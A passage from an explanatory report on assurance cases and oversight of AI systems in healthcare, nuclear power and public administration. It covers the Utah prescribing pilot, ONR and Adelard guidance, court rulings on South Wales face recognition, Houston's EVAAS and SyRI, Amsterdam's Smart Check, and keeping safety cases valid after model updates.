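
Sujan and colleagues, who include two York specialists in safety cases, compared six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts reviewed the literature on each industry over three months in 2011, and the findings were then discussed at a workshop. They found that industries had adopted safety cases because writing down the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit, rather than because anyone had measured the benefits. Regulators certify airliners without requiring safety cases, yet airliners have extremely few accidents.

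The review also found practical problems. Petrochemical safety reports often ran to several hundred pages, and a company could pay consultants to write a standard report with little involvement from the people who ran the plant. In aviation, regulators might not have enough qualified staff to review the cases.

Hospitals also lack an agreed way to decide when a risk is low enough, such as the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard that the other six industries have. In the NHS, improvement teams largely decided for themselves which risks to reduce and by how much, so a ward that had to prove it was "acceptably safe" would have had no agreed standard to meet.

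Sujan and colleagues therefore recommended that hospitals use safety cases to describe their risks openly, rather than to prove to a regulator that the hospitals are safe. Researchers had already tried this for the handover from day staff to night staff. Hospitals would need assurance that regulators would not penalise them for being candid. The advice suits a hospital's existing routines, which have to continue whatever risks the safety case describes. It is less helpful for a new AI product, because the hospital can still reject it and needs to know whether the risk is acceptable.

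### What a clean record in Utah would show

One way to make that decision is to start small and relax supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

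If the doctors find no serious error in the first 100 patients, they can rule out only error rates above about 3%, by the 3/n rule. A system that made a serious error with one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%, and the same system would have less than a 1% chance of a clean record. But a system that made a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of a clean record after 500 patients. If it went on to treat 100,000 people, it would make about 100 such errors.

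The record provides even less evidence about small groups. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first 500 will include about ten of them, and ten correct decisions rule out only error rates above 26%. The state could learn more by having doctors review every prescription for a pregnant patient, regardless of how many patients the system had already treated.

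The two stages also provide different evidence. In the first, a doctor stops a bad prescription before the patient receives it, so the record shows how often doctors disagree with the system, not how often patients are harmed. Only the second stage, which covers the next 400 patients, shows what happens without prior approval. A reviewer who sees only what a patient typed may also miss information the patient left out.

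After that, how soon the doctor finds an error depends largely on how many prescriptions she checks each week. If she checks 50 and one in 200 contains a serious error, she has about a 22% chance of seeing one in a given week. She would probably find one within three weeks, but by then many other patients could have received a wrong prescription.

For acne creams this may be a reasonable way to learn, because most mistakes would be minor and patients could stop the treatment. The short list limits the harm even before there is any record. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for the sepsis model, because a single wrong dose could kill a patient.

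### What Adelard told the nuclear regulator

Nuclear operators also have to limit the harm an AI system can do, because they can't show that it will rarely fail. That is the main conclusion of Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. The report considers uses of AI at four levels of autonomy.

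| Level | Possible use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A language model finds or summarises plant documents | The operator may not notice what it left out |
| Advice | A model predicts when a part will need maintenance | Operators may trust it too much, or ignore it after false alarms |
| Limited control | A model adjusts the flow through one pipe | Engineers know the range of its outputs, but not when it will choose a wrong one |
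| Full autonomy | A robot plans its own route and work during a clean-up | Nobody can list everything it might do |

British nuclear operators normally justify a computer-based system in two parts. They show that its makers followed excellent practice at every stage ("production excellence") and that independent specialists have examined the result ("independent confidence building measures"). Adelard finds both parts insufficient for AI components. Good practice for building them is unsettled and may soon be out of date. Even a careful process can't remove faults stage by stage, because engineers can't trace a wrong output to a particular design decision.

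The independent specialists can do little with a trained model except test it. For ordinary software, they can test values on either side of a limit and infer how the program behaves in between. But a trained model may fail between two inputs that it handled correctly, far from any limit the testers thought of. Adelard concludes that for now an AI component can't be as reliable as conventional software. It also advises operators not to rely on a model's confidence scores, because there is little evidence that the scores match the model's chance of being right.

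The safety case therefore has to be mainly about the system around the model. Adelard suggests three claims, which operators can combine:

- The plant stays safe whatever the AI does. For example, a physical stop may prevent a valve from opening too far.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but a monitor or a person will prevent it.
- The AI adds some risk but removes a greater one, such as workers' exposure to radiation, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

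The first claim is the easiest to support, but Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same physical stop would be just as safe, so the operator must also show that the AI does the job better than the alternatives. For the second claim, the operator has to show that a supervisor would notice the failure and have enough time to act, because putting a person in charge may otherwise only provide someone to blame.

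Adelard still asks operators for evidence about the model. They should show that the training and test data are relevant to the plant, trustworthy and sufficient, including for accidents and broken sensors. They should also record the versions of the data, training process and model, and expect to repeat all the tests if any of these change. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to justify a model that keeps learning in use.

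### Weld films and radioactive waste

ONR tried out such arguments with nuclear companies in a "regulatory sandbox", where they discuss a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes mock assurance cases built around three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it will continue to meet them. The participants also drew on AMLAS.

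In one proposal, a model inspects X-ray films of welds, and a radiographer reviews the films it flags for serious defects but only a sample of the rest. The target is the existing industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects, shown with 95% confidence. The model could meet this target by finding all 29 defects in a test set representative of those it will encounter, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If it missed one, it would need to find 45 out of 46. Even this many real defects may be difficult to collect, because good manufacturing leaves few.

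Suppose 100 of 10,000 welds have serious defects and the model finds 90 of them. If the radiographer checks a random 5% of the films the model cleared, she has only about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten it missed. Human inspectors also miss defects, but a model may miss the same kind every time. ONR also notes that the developers trained and tested the models without any images of sound welds. Such tests cannot show how often the models would raise false alarms on sound welds, which will make up most of what they inspect.

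Another proposal uses a camera and a trained model to pick out particular items of radioactive waste, a job workers now do by hand. The model detects about 80% of these items, while the manual process, which includes a radiation check, sends no waste to the wrong place. The developers want to match that record and work faster. A conventional gamma detector would check the items the model identifies, but might never examine those the model misses. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that the technology could save more than £400 million, so the operators have a strong reason to find a solution.

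ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with its existing rules, but it did not approve either one. It suggests strict controls at first, which operators could relax as they learn how often the AI fails. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) likewise recommends starting with uses that have little effect on safety. It puts the industry still early in the first of three phases, and AI in control rooms in the third, three to ten years away.

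## What happens when a public body cannot show how its system decides?

Judges in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have ruled against public bodies that could not show how their systems decided, although nobody had proved that the systems were biased or inaccurate. Nuclear operators have to persuade a specialist regulator before they use AI in a plant, but police forces, school districts and welfare offices often need no such permission. Nobody may ask them for an explanation until the system has affected someone, and a judge may be the first person with the power to require one.

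### A police force that had not tested its software

South Wales Police used live face recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras scanned people as they passed, and software compared their faces with a watchlist that usually had 400 to 800 names. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, challenged the practice in court. He lost in 2019, but in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal decided largely in his favour.

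British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. The duty is about process, so a body can breach it even if its policy harms nobody. The body must also seek relevant information it lacks, and it cannot delegate the duty.

The force claimed it had seen no bias. Its evidence came from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He classed 98.5% of the people in the false alerts as "white north European", which leaves about three others. The judges replied that he did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people. If 5,000 of them belonged to other ethnic groups, their false alert rate would be 0.06%, against 0.22% for everyone else. If only 500 did, their rate would be 0.6%, about three times the rate for everyone else. The officer's figures fit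 both possibilities, and the force could not find out which was closer to the truth because, to protect privacy, it immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match.

The force should have been worried anyway, because 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. The officer attributed several of these errors to two faces with such generic features that the software kept matching them to other people. That explanation may be right, but it describes a fault in the software and doesn't show that the fault affects men and women equally.

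Bridges' expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said that nobody could rule out bias without knowing the make-up of the training data. A manager at the supplier answered that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The force obtained this statement only after Bridges sued. Without deciding which witness was right, the judges held that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable but did not excuse the force from its own duty to find out whether the system was biased.

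The force could have found out another way, by asking volunteers of known sex and ethnicity to walk past the cameras, putting some of them on a watchlist and counting the errors for each group. The supplier would not have had to reveal anything, and the result would have been better evidence than the training data, since a model trained on balanced data can still make more errors for one group than another.

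The force also relied on the officers who check every match before anyone approaches a member of the public. The Court of Appeal observed that people also misidentify strangers, and that the check did not address the complaint that the force had never investigated the software. The force was only running a trial, but the judges thought that a trial was, if anything, a more important time to gather such information.

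The court declared the force's use of the system unlawful on privacy and data protection grounds as well. Both sides had agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed, so the ruling did not ban the technology.

### Scores that nobody in Houston could check

From 2011, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with the state average. SAS, a private software company, calculated the ratings with a secret program called EVAAS, which divided each teacher's estimated effect by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and reported that 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years.

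Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether teachers could challenge their value-added scores before losing their jobs. The district said it had dismissed nobody on the score alone, but its letters to some teachers gave low scores as a reason for dismissal.

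The district could show very little about how SAS had calculated the scores. It did not have the program, and it admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. It also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would get.

Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district said it would have to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' ratings. The judge was troubled by the cost argument, but more by the implication that one wrong score could alter all the others, because a teacher could then verify her own score only by seeing the data behind everyone's.

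He relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. A description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. Houston had similarly given its teachers a general description of EVAAS and a guide to reading their reports.

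The district argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but added that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. If the secrecy was incompatible with those rights, the remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". A public body that buys a product whose workings are secret therefore bears the legal risk, while the supplier may lose only a customer.

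The teachers lost their other claims, including that using the scores was irrational because they measured teaching so poorly. The judge held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Under this ruling, a district may use a crude score, but it may not take away a teacher's job because of a score she has no meaningful way to check.

The May 2017 ruling let the claim about checking the scores go to trial, but the district settled that October. It had ended its contract with SAS the year before. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

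### A fraud model that the Dutch State kept secret

The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of records to look for benefit and tax fraud. The software gave people points for risk indicators, with more points for unlikely ones, and flagged those whose total passed a cut-off. After a human check, officials could file a "risk report" on a person without having to tell them, and the report could stay in a register for two years.

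NJCM, a Dutch human rights organisation, sued the State together with other groups, with support from a trade union federation. The State claimed that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and that officials had validated its indicators. But it would not disclose the model or the indicators, because people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not determine whether the State's description was correct.

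The court accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion into private life. But officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a real risk that it would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, though it did not find that SyRI discriminated. Without seeing the indicators, nobody could assess whether the State had dealt with that risk. The court therefore found the law behind SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", in breach of the right to private life. The human check for errors was not a sufficient safeguard, because the way officials made the final selection was also secret.

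Secrecy to prevent cheating is easier to defend than commercial secrecy. One of the government's examples of a suspicious pattern was a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles within a short time. A dishonest claimant who knew this could register the vehicles in a relative's name. The court did not demand that the State publish everything, but wrote that the law needed either insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. An independent body that examined the model in confidence might have been such a safeguard. SyRI's only advisory group consisted of organisations that had an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

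In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI provisions did not bind the successful claimants or the people they represented. It refused to order the State to disclose the model, so the claimants won without learning how it worked. Privacy First, one of those claimants, reports that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019.

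### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year the Dutch learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, the city wanted to show it could do better.

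Caseworkers normally decide which applications to investigate. Investigators can then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city claimed Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors, without bias. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

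The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose workings people can follow fairly easily. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age.

Unlike the State in the SyRI case, Amsterdam gave outsiders the model. It immediately answered a public records request from journalists, and later ran their tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

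| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row makes the model look biased against Dutch applicants, while the others make it look biased against non-Dutch applicants, the same kind of conflict as between groups A and B. The city chose the second row as its test of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But an applicant who has done nothing wrong probably cares more about the third row, where the difference is 70%. The gap is smaller in the second row because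 only 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of them could be wrongly flagged.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite for applications that had not needed investigation. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the flags became less equally reliable, and parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis, fared worse than before.

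In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. More than half of the training examples had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold for flagging was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags, but would not obviously have removed the new bias.

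In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

### Did the model fail, or did the method work?

The model failed to meet the standards that Amsterdam's officials had set beforehand. The case for the method is that the city discovered this within months, from a limited number of applications, and then stopped using the model, whereas the false accusations in the childcare scandal went on for six years. Amsterdam also had a politician who was willing to act on the failure.

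The city's own account of the model is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The page gives no figures for the first two findings. The less favourable account from Lighthouse Reports is easier to check because it includes figures, which the city calculated.

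The two accounts of bias may be closer than they look. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women. Women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, so chance alone could explain it. If the model were fair and wrongly flagged 15% of each sex, the city would have needed about 6,700 people of each sex for an 80% chance of showing that the two rates were within 2 points of each other. A pilot of this size could have revealed a very unfair model but was too small to show that a fair model was fair. The statistics therefore lend some support to the project manager, Paul de Koning, who wanted another twelve months of testing.

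Another weakness of the pilot was that, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city had earlier tested its caseworkers for bias, which public bodies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. When it dropped the model, which might have been biased, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

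Stopping was still reasonable, because the city had promised to show that the model did not discriminate and was unable to do so. Its mistake was to require that evidence only for the model. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications during the pilot, and investigators had judged both halves without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged each one, the city would at least have learned which process did less harm.

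The bias tests did not address everyone's objection either. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included people on benefits, reviewed the plan in 2021, and the city dropped age and some other variables in response. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, because it thought that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and elected councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The city could have held a vote on whether screening everyone was proportionate before it spent three years on the model, because that question did not depend on the pilot's results.

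Amsterdam's openness also exposed a gap in its records. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Some of the new results differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions stayed the same. A city that never expected to be questioned would probably do worse than Amsterdam, which wanted outside scrutiny and still could not fully reproduce its own work two years later.

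### Rights of access that come with the contract

Houston could not hand over a program it had never received. A public body can avoid that position by securing access in the contract.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments that use proprietary software to keep the right to examine and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case. They may let outside experts do so, and the supplier's secrets remain protected from the public. In Houston, a clause like this would have allowed an independent expert to recalculate a teacher's disputed score, though the teacher would still have needed the expert to check the data behind it.

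The directive also requires departments to test for unintended bias before they start using a system, which South Wales Police had not done. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and its likely effects. The answers place the system at one of four levels of impact, with stricter duties at the higher levels, and the department publishes the result. Since the department answers the questions itself, a system may be placed at a low level because the answers were too optimistic.

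### What a court can learn from a register

Canada's published assessments work as a public register of automated systems, and Britain and the Netherlands also have registers. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe a tool's purpose, owner, supplier, data and risks, and how staff use its results. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The Dutch Algorithm Register covers municipalities as well as the national government.

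The table uses Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register to compare what a register offers with what judges have asked for. The text comes from the machine-translated English version of the entry, titled *Researchworthiness*.

| What judges wanted to know | What the Smart Check entry contains |
|---|---|
| Had the public body tested for bias? | A statement that it had, and that the model treats groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but no figures |
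| Can a person check her own result? | The kinds of data used, such as assets and housing, but not their weights or the threshold of 0.56 |
| Has anyone independent verified the model? | A list of the city's impact assessments, but no outside test results |
| Does a person really decide? | A description of three steps in which employees review the case, but nothing about how often they disagree with the model |

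An applicant's lawyer could still use the entry to establish that the system existed, who was responsible for it and what the city said it would do. The entry links to the data protection assessment and names a human rights assessment that the lawyer could request. If officials had skipped one of the three steps in a particular case, she could quote the city's description against it.

The entry could not show what happened to her client because it contains no individual scores and does not identify which version of the model was running on a given day. Courts have already found general descriptions like this insufficient, including the one Houston's teachers had and the Dutch State's announcements of each SyRI project in the official gazette.

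A court would also have to be careful about treating the register entry as current. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman stopped the pilot, and it gives the system's status as "out of use". Yet it still states that the model can judge which applications to investigate better than a member of staff can, and that the city will decide what to do once the pilot is over. It does not mention the results or the reason for stopping. Sources also disagree about when the pilot ran. The register gives April to July 2023, the city's research site April to August, and Lighthouse Reports June to August.

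One neglected entry does not show how common the problem is, but a register that records only what officials expected before launch will be least accurate about the systems that went wrong. Amsterdam could correct this entry in an afternoon by adding the date the pilot ended, its error rates for each group and the alderman's reason for ending it. Another city considering a similar model could then learn from the result without finding the journalists' investigation.

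## How is the case kept valid after the system changes?

An assurance case can go out of date, as Amsterdam's register entry did, and the consequences are worse if people still rely on it. Much of the argument consists of predictions, so Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, think it almost inevitable that a case will need updating, even if nobody changes the system or the rules.

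One example is a buzzer that sounds in the cab when a British train passes a signal at danger. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to it. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may come to cancel it instinctively. The assumption is then false, even though the train has not changed.

A case for an AI system can become invalid in more ways. The developer may retrain the model, or a supplier may update it. Staff may find new uses for it, as when a manager in the benefits office starts using the scores to choose whose homes to visit. The applicants may also change. Suppose the city opens the benefit to self-employed people, whose irregular incomes raise their scores. If they make up 30% of sound applications, and the model flags 10% of theirs and 3% of everyone else's, the overall rate is 5.1%. That exceeds the city's 5% limit, even though the model, threshold and staff haven't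 changed.

### Which claims survive retraining?

Suppose instead that the applicants stay the same but the supplier retrains the model, replacing version 3.2 with 3.3. Under Kelly and McDermid's approach, the city would first trace which parts of the argument the change affects and then repair them. Doubtful evidence can undermine every claim above it in the diagram, and a change of context can undermine everything argued within that context. The table applies this to the city's case.

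| Claim | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors drew the 600 files at random | Keeps its evidence | The draw did not involve the model |
| They judged correctly which applications were in order | Keeps its evidence | Their judgements concern the files, not the model |
| The model flags at most 5% of sound applications | Loses its evidence | The 18 flags came from version 3.2 |
| The rates for groups A and B differ by at most 2 points | Still unsupported | The first audit was too small, and its flags are now out of date as well |
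| Officials check every flag properly | Doubtful | More flags, or flags of a new kind, may leave them less time for each |
| The city loses fewer than 1 application in 10,000 | Probably keeps its evidence | The intake software is the same, but somebody should confirm this |

The files and the auditors' judgements are still valid, so the city can run version 3.3 on the same 600 files within minutes. Suppose it flags 24 of them, or 4.0%. That is below the limit, but the 95% interval now extends to about 5.9%, so the audit no longer supports the claim. The city could raise the threshold for flags, weaken its claim to 6%, or audit more files. About 2,000 files in total would be enough if the rate stayed at 4%.

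The quick test is misleading if the supplier trained version 3.3 on those 600 files, or if applicants no longer resemble the people in them.

A case survives change better if it has more than one kind of evidence and some margin. Kelly and McDermid describe a reactor shutdown system that had to respond within 5 seconds. Code analysis put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. When engineers discovered a flaw in the analysis tool, the tests still supported the claim by a wide margin. The city's case had only one kind of evidence and almost no margin.

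### Stating in advance what would refute a claim

Gradual changes are harder to catch, because no new version prompts a review. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a safety case that engineers keep up to date throughout a system's life, using data from its operation. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) divides such a case into a static part containing the arguments and a dynamic part containing the measurements.

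Denney and Pai give the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of the runway. Another mechanism disengages the network if it fails. To free the runway sooner, operators might delay disengaging it in good weather. Nothing goes wrong, so they relax another precaution. The risk grows while the record stays clean, which is called practical drift. Suppose the approved limit is one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations, and the true rate has risen to ten times that. After 20,000 operations, there is still an 82% chance that no departures have been seen. Denney and Pai therefore measure the precautions as well, for instance by counting how often the mechanism fails to disengage the network when it should.

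The UL 4600 standard requires measurements of this kind, which it calls safety performance indicators. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. A measurement beyond the threshold means the claim is false, but one within it does not prove the claim true, because an indicator may miss some violations.

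Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as appeals that applicants win. Leading indicators are meant to give earlier warning, such as a rise in the share of flags that officials confirm in under a minute. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires developers to consider at each software update whether the indicators need to change. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends attaching indicators to assumptions as well as claims. If the city had attached an indicator to its assumption about who applies, it could have seen the share of self-employed applicants rising before the error rate passed 5%.

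Thresholds also have to allow for chance. Suppose auditors examine 100 new sound applications each month, and the city treats more than five flags as proof that its 5% claim is false. A model with a true rate of 3% would cross that threshold in about 8% of months, so the city would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A model with a true rate of 7% would go unnoticed in 29% of months. Larger samples would reduce both errors but require more auditors. With only 100 files, crossing the threshold is a good reason to investigate but does not prove the claim false.

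Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, recognise that perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient for a complex system in an unpredictable environment. They propose further indicators to monitor the first ones. One would report any harm that the first indicators had failed to predict. Another would show when new violations were arriving before staff had finished analysing earlier ones of the same kind. They have not yet tested this idea. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper about robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications of dynamic cases are scarce.

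### Letting a rule block the release

Many software companies test every new version automatically and release it only if it passes. Continuous assurance applies the same practice to the evidence in an assurance case. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI-26) proposes storing each claim as a record that software can read. The record contains the property, the measurement, its result, the conditions and a hash of the tested file. When a developer changes a data set, the software finds and rechecks every claim that depends on it. The release may go ahead only if the results satisfy a written policy. The city's policy could require the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, which would block version 3.3.

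Zhao illustrates the framework with a worked example of a chatbot that answers questions from a library of documents. The library has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%, and the developer adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software calculates an average of 92% without anyone checking the merged library. Some weeks after release, a monitoring program finds that the rate of factual errors in the answers has risen from 2% to 5%. Under the policy, the engineers are alerted at 3% and the previous version is restored above 4%, so the increase triggers both responses. The example contains only the alert and the rollback, although the abstract says the case study shows the framework blocking deployments that break the policy. The example shows how the parts fit together but is not a trial on a product with real users.

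Zhao acknowledges that the framework works best with evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. The framework also depends on simple rules for combining results. The 92% average matches the accuracy users see only if they ask about all the documents equally often. If half their questions concerned the new documents, they would see 87.5%. Another rule gives a pair of models the lower of their two robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but if the pair is right only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, the true score could be as low as 0.4.

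### When does a change need fresh approval?

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance are exempt, but Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that nobody has settled how detailed the specification must be. In their view, retraining a medical model is a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation.

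The city should be careful about retraining the benefits model itself, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If self-employed people started applying, that would probably not require a new assessment, since nobody would have modified the system, so only monitoring would reveal the problem.

Reassessment can also discourage improvements. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers in Europe to sell medical AI that never changes, even though a fixed model loses accuracy as patients and clinical practice change.

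The FDA can approve a range of changes in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan does not give blanket permission for a model to learn on its own or for new uses.

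One authorised example is Fibresolve, which helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung function. The plan required it to detect more than 30% of cases, correctly clear more than 80% of other patients, and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217. Version 1 detected 34 and cleared 188. Chance could explain both improvements, but the 95% interval for the change in detection ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, which rules out a 10-point loss.

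This is good evidence that the update did not make the system much worse for patients like those 300. It is weaker evidence about today's patients, because the scans came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018. The paper, whose authors include the manufacturer's staff, also acknowledges that reusing the patients from version 1's main study is not a new independent test. The 10-point margin is also generous, and if each version were compared only with the one before it, several permitted losses could add up. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised prevents this.

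Few manufacturers seem to have used such plans so far. Khan and Saeed cite a study that found limited use among the machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024.

### A supplier that changes the model overnight

A change control plan is little use to an organisation that does not control the changes. Suppose the benefits office summarises applicants' letters with a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier installs a new version, and some summaries no longer mention that the applicant has lost a job, even though nobody at the city has changed anything. Lee and colleagues point out that such updates undermine the assumption that an owner can freeze the system it has assured.

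Khan and Saeed work through a similar case, in which a supplier retrains the model behind a service that ranks patients by urgency. They would treat this as a substantial modification even though the company offering the service did not make the change. They propose returning to the last validated version, repeating the tests, including those for dangerous symptoms and for subgroups of patients, and then renewing the conformity assessment. This plan depends on a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes. Without suitable terms, the company may bear the full legal duty but be unable to get the information it needs from the supplier. A small city may lack the bargaining power to obtain such terms.

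Version pinning means asking the supplier for a particular dated version of the model instead of the latest one. This works only while the supplier keeps that version running, so the contract should specify how long it will do so. The city also has to trust that the version name still refers to the same system. It can't compute the hash of a model it never receives, and the supplier could change the filters or hidden instructions around the model without changing its name.

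Regression tests, which repeat old tests to check whether anything has stopped working, can reveal changes that the supplier didn't announce. The city could have the model summarise the same 150 letters every night. If a change spoils 2% of summaries, a representative set of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it spoils only one in 1,000, the chance is 14%. The wording may vary from night to night even if the system hasn't changed, so the test should look for particular facts, such as the lost job, instead of identical text.

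If a test fails and the old version is gone, officials will have to read the letters themselves, and the city needs enough staff for that. The city could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it would then need people to maintain the model and might have to accept a less capable one.

### Does automatic updating remove the judgement?

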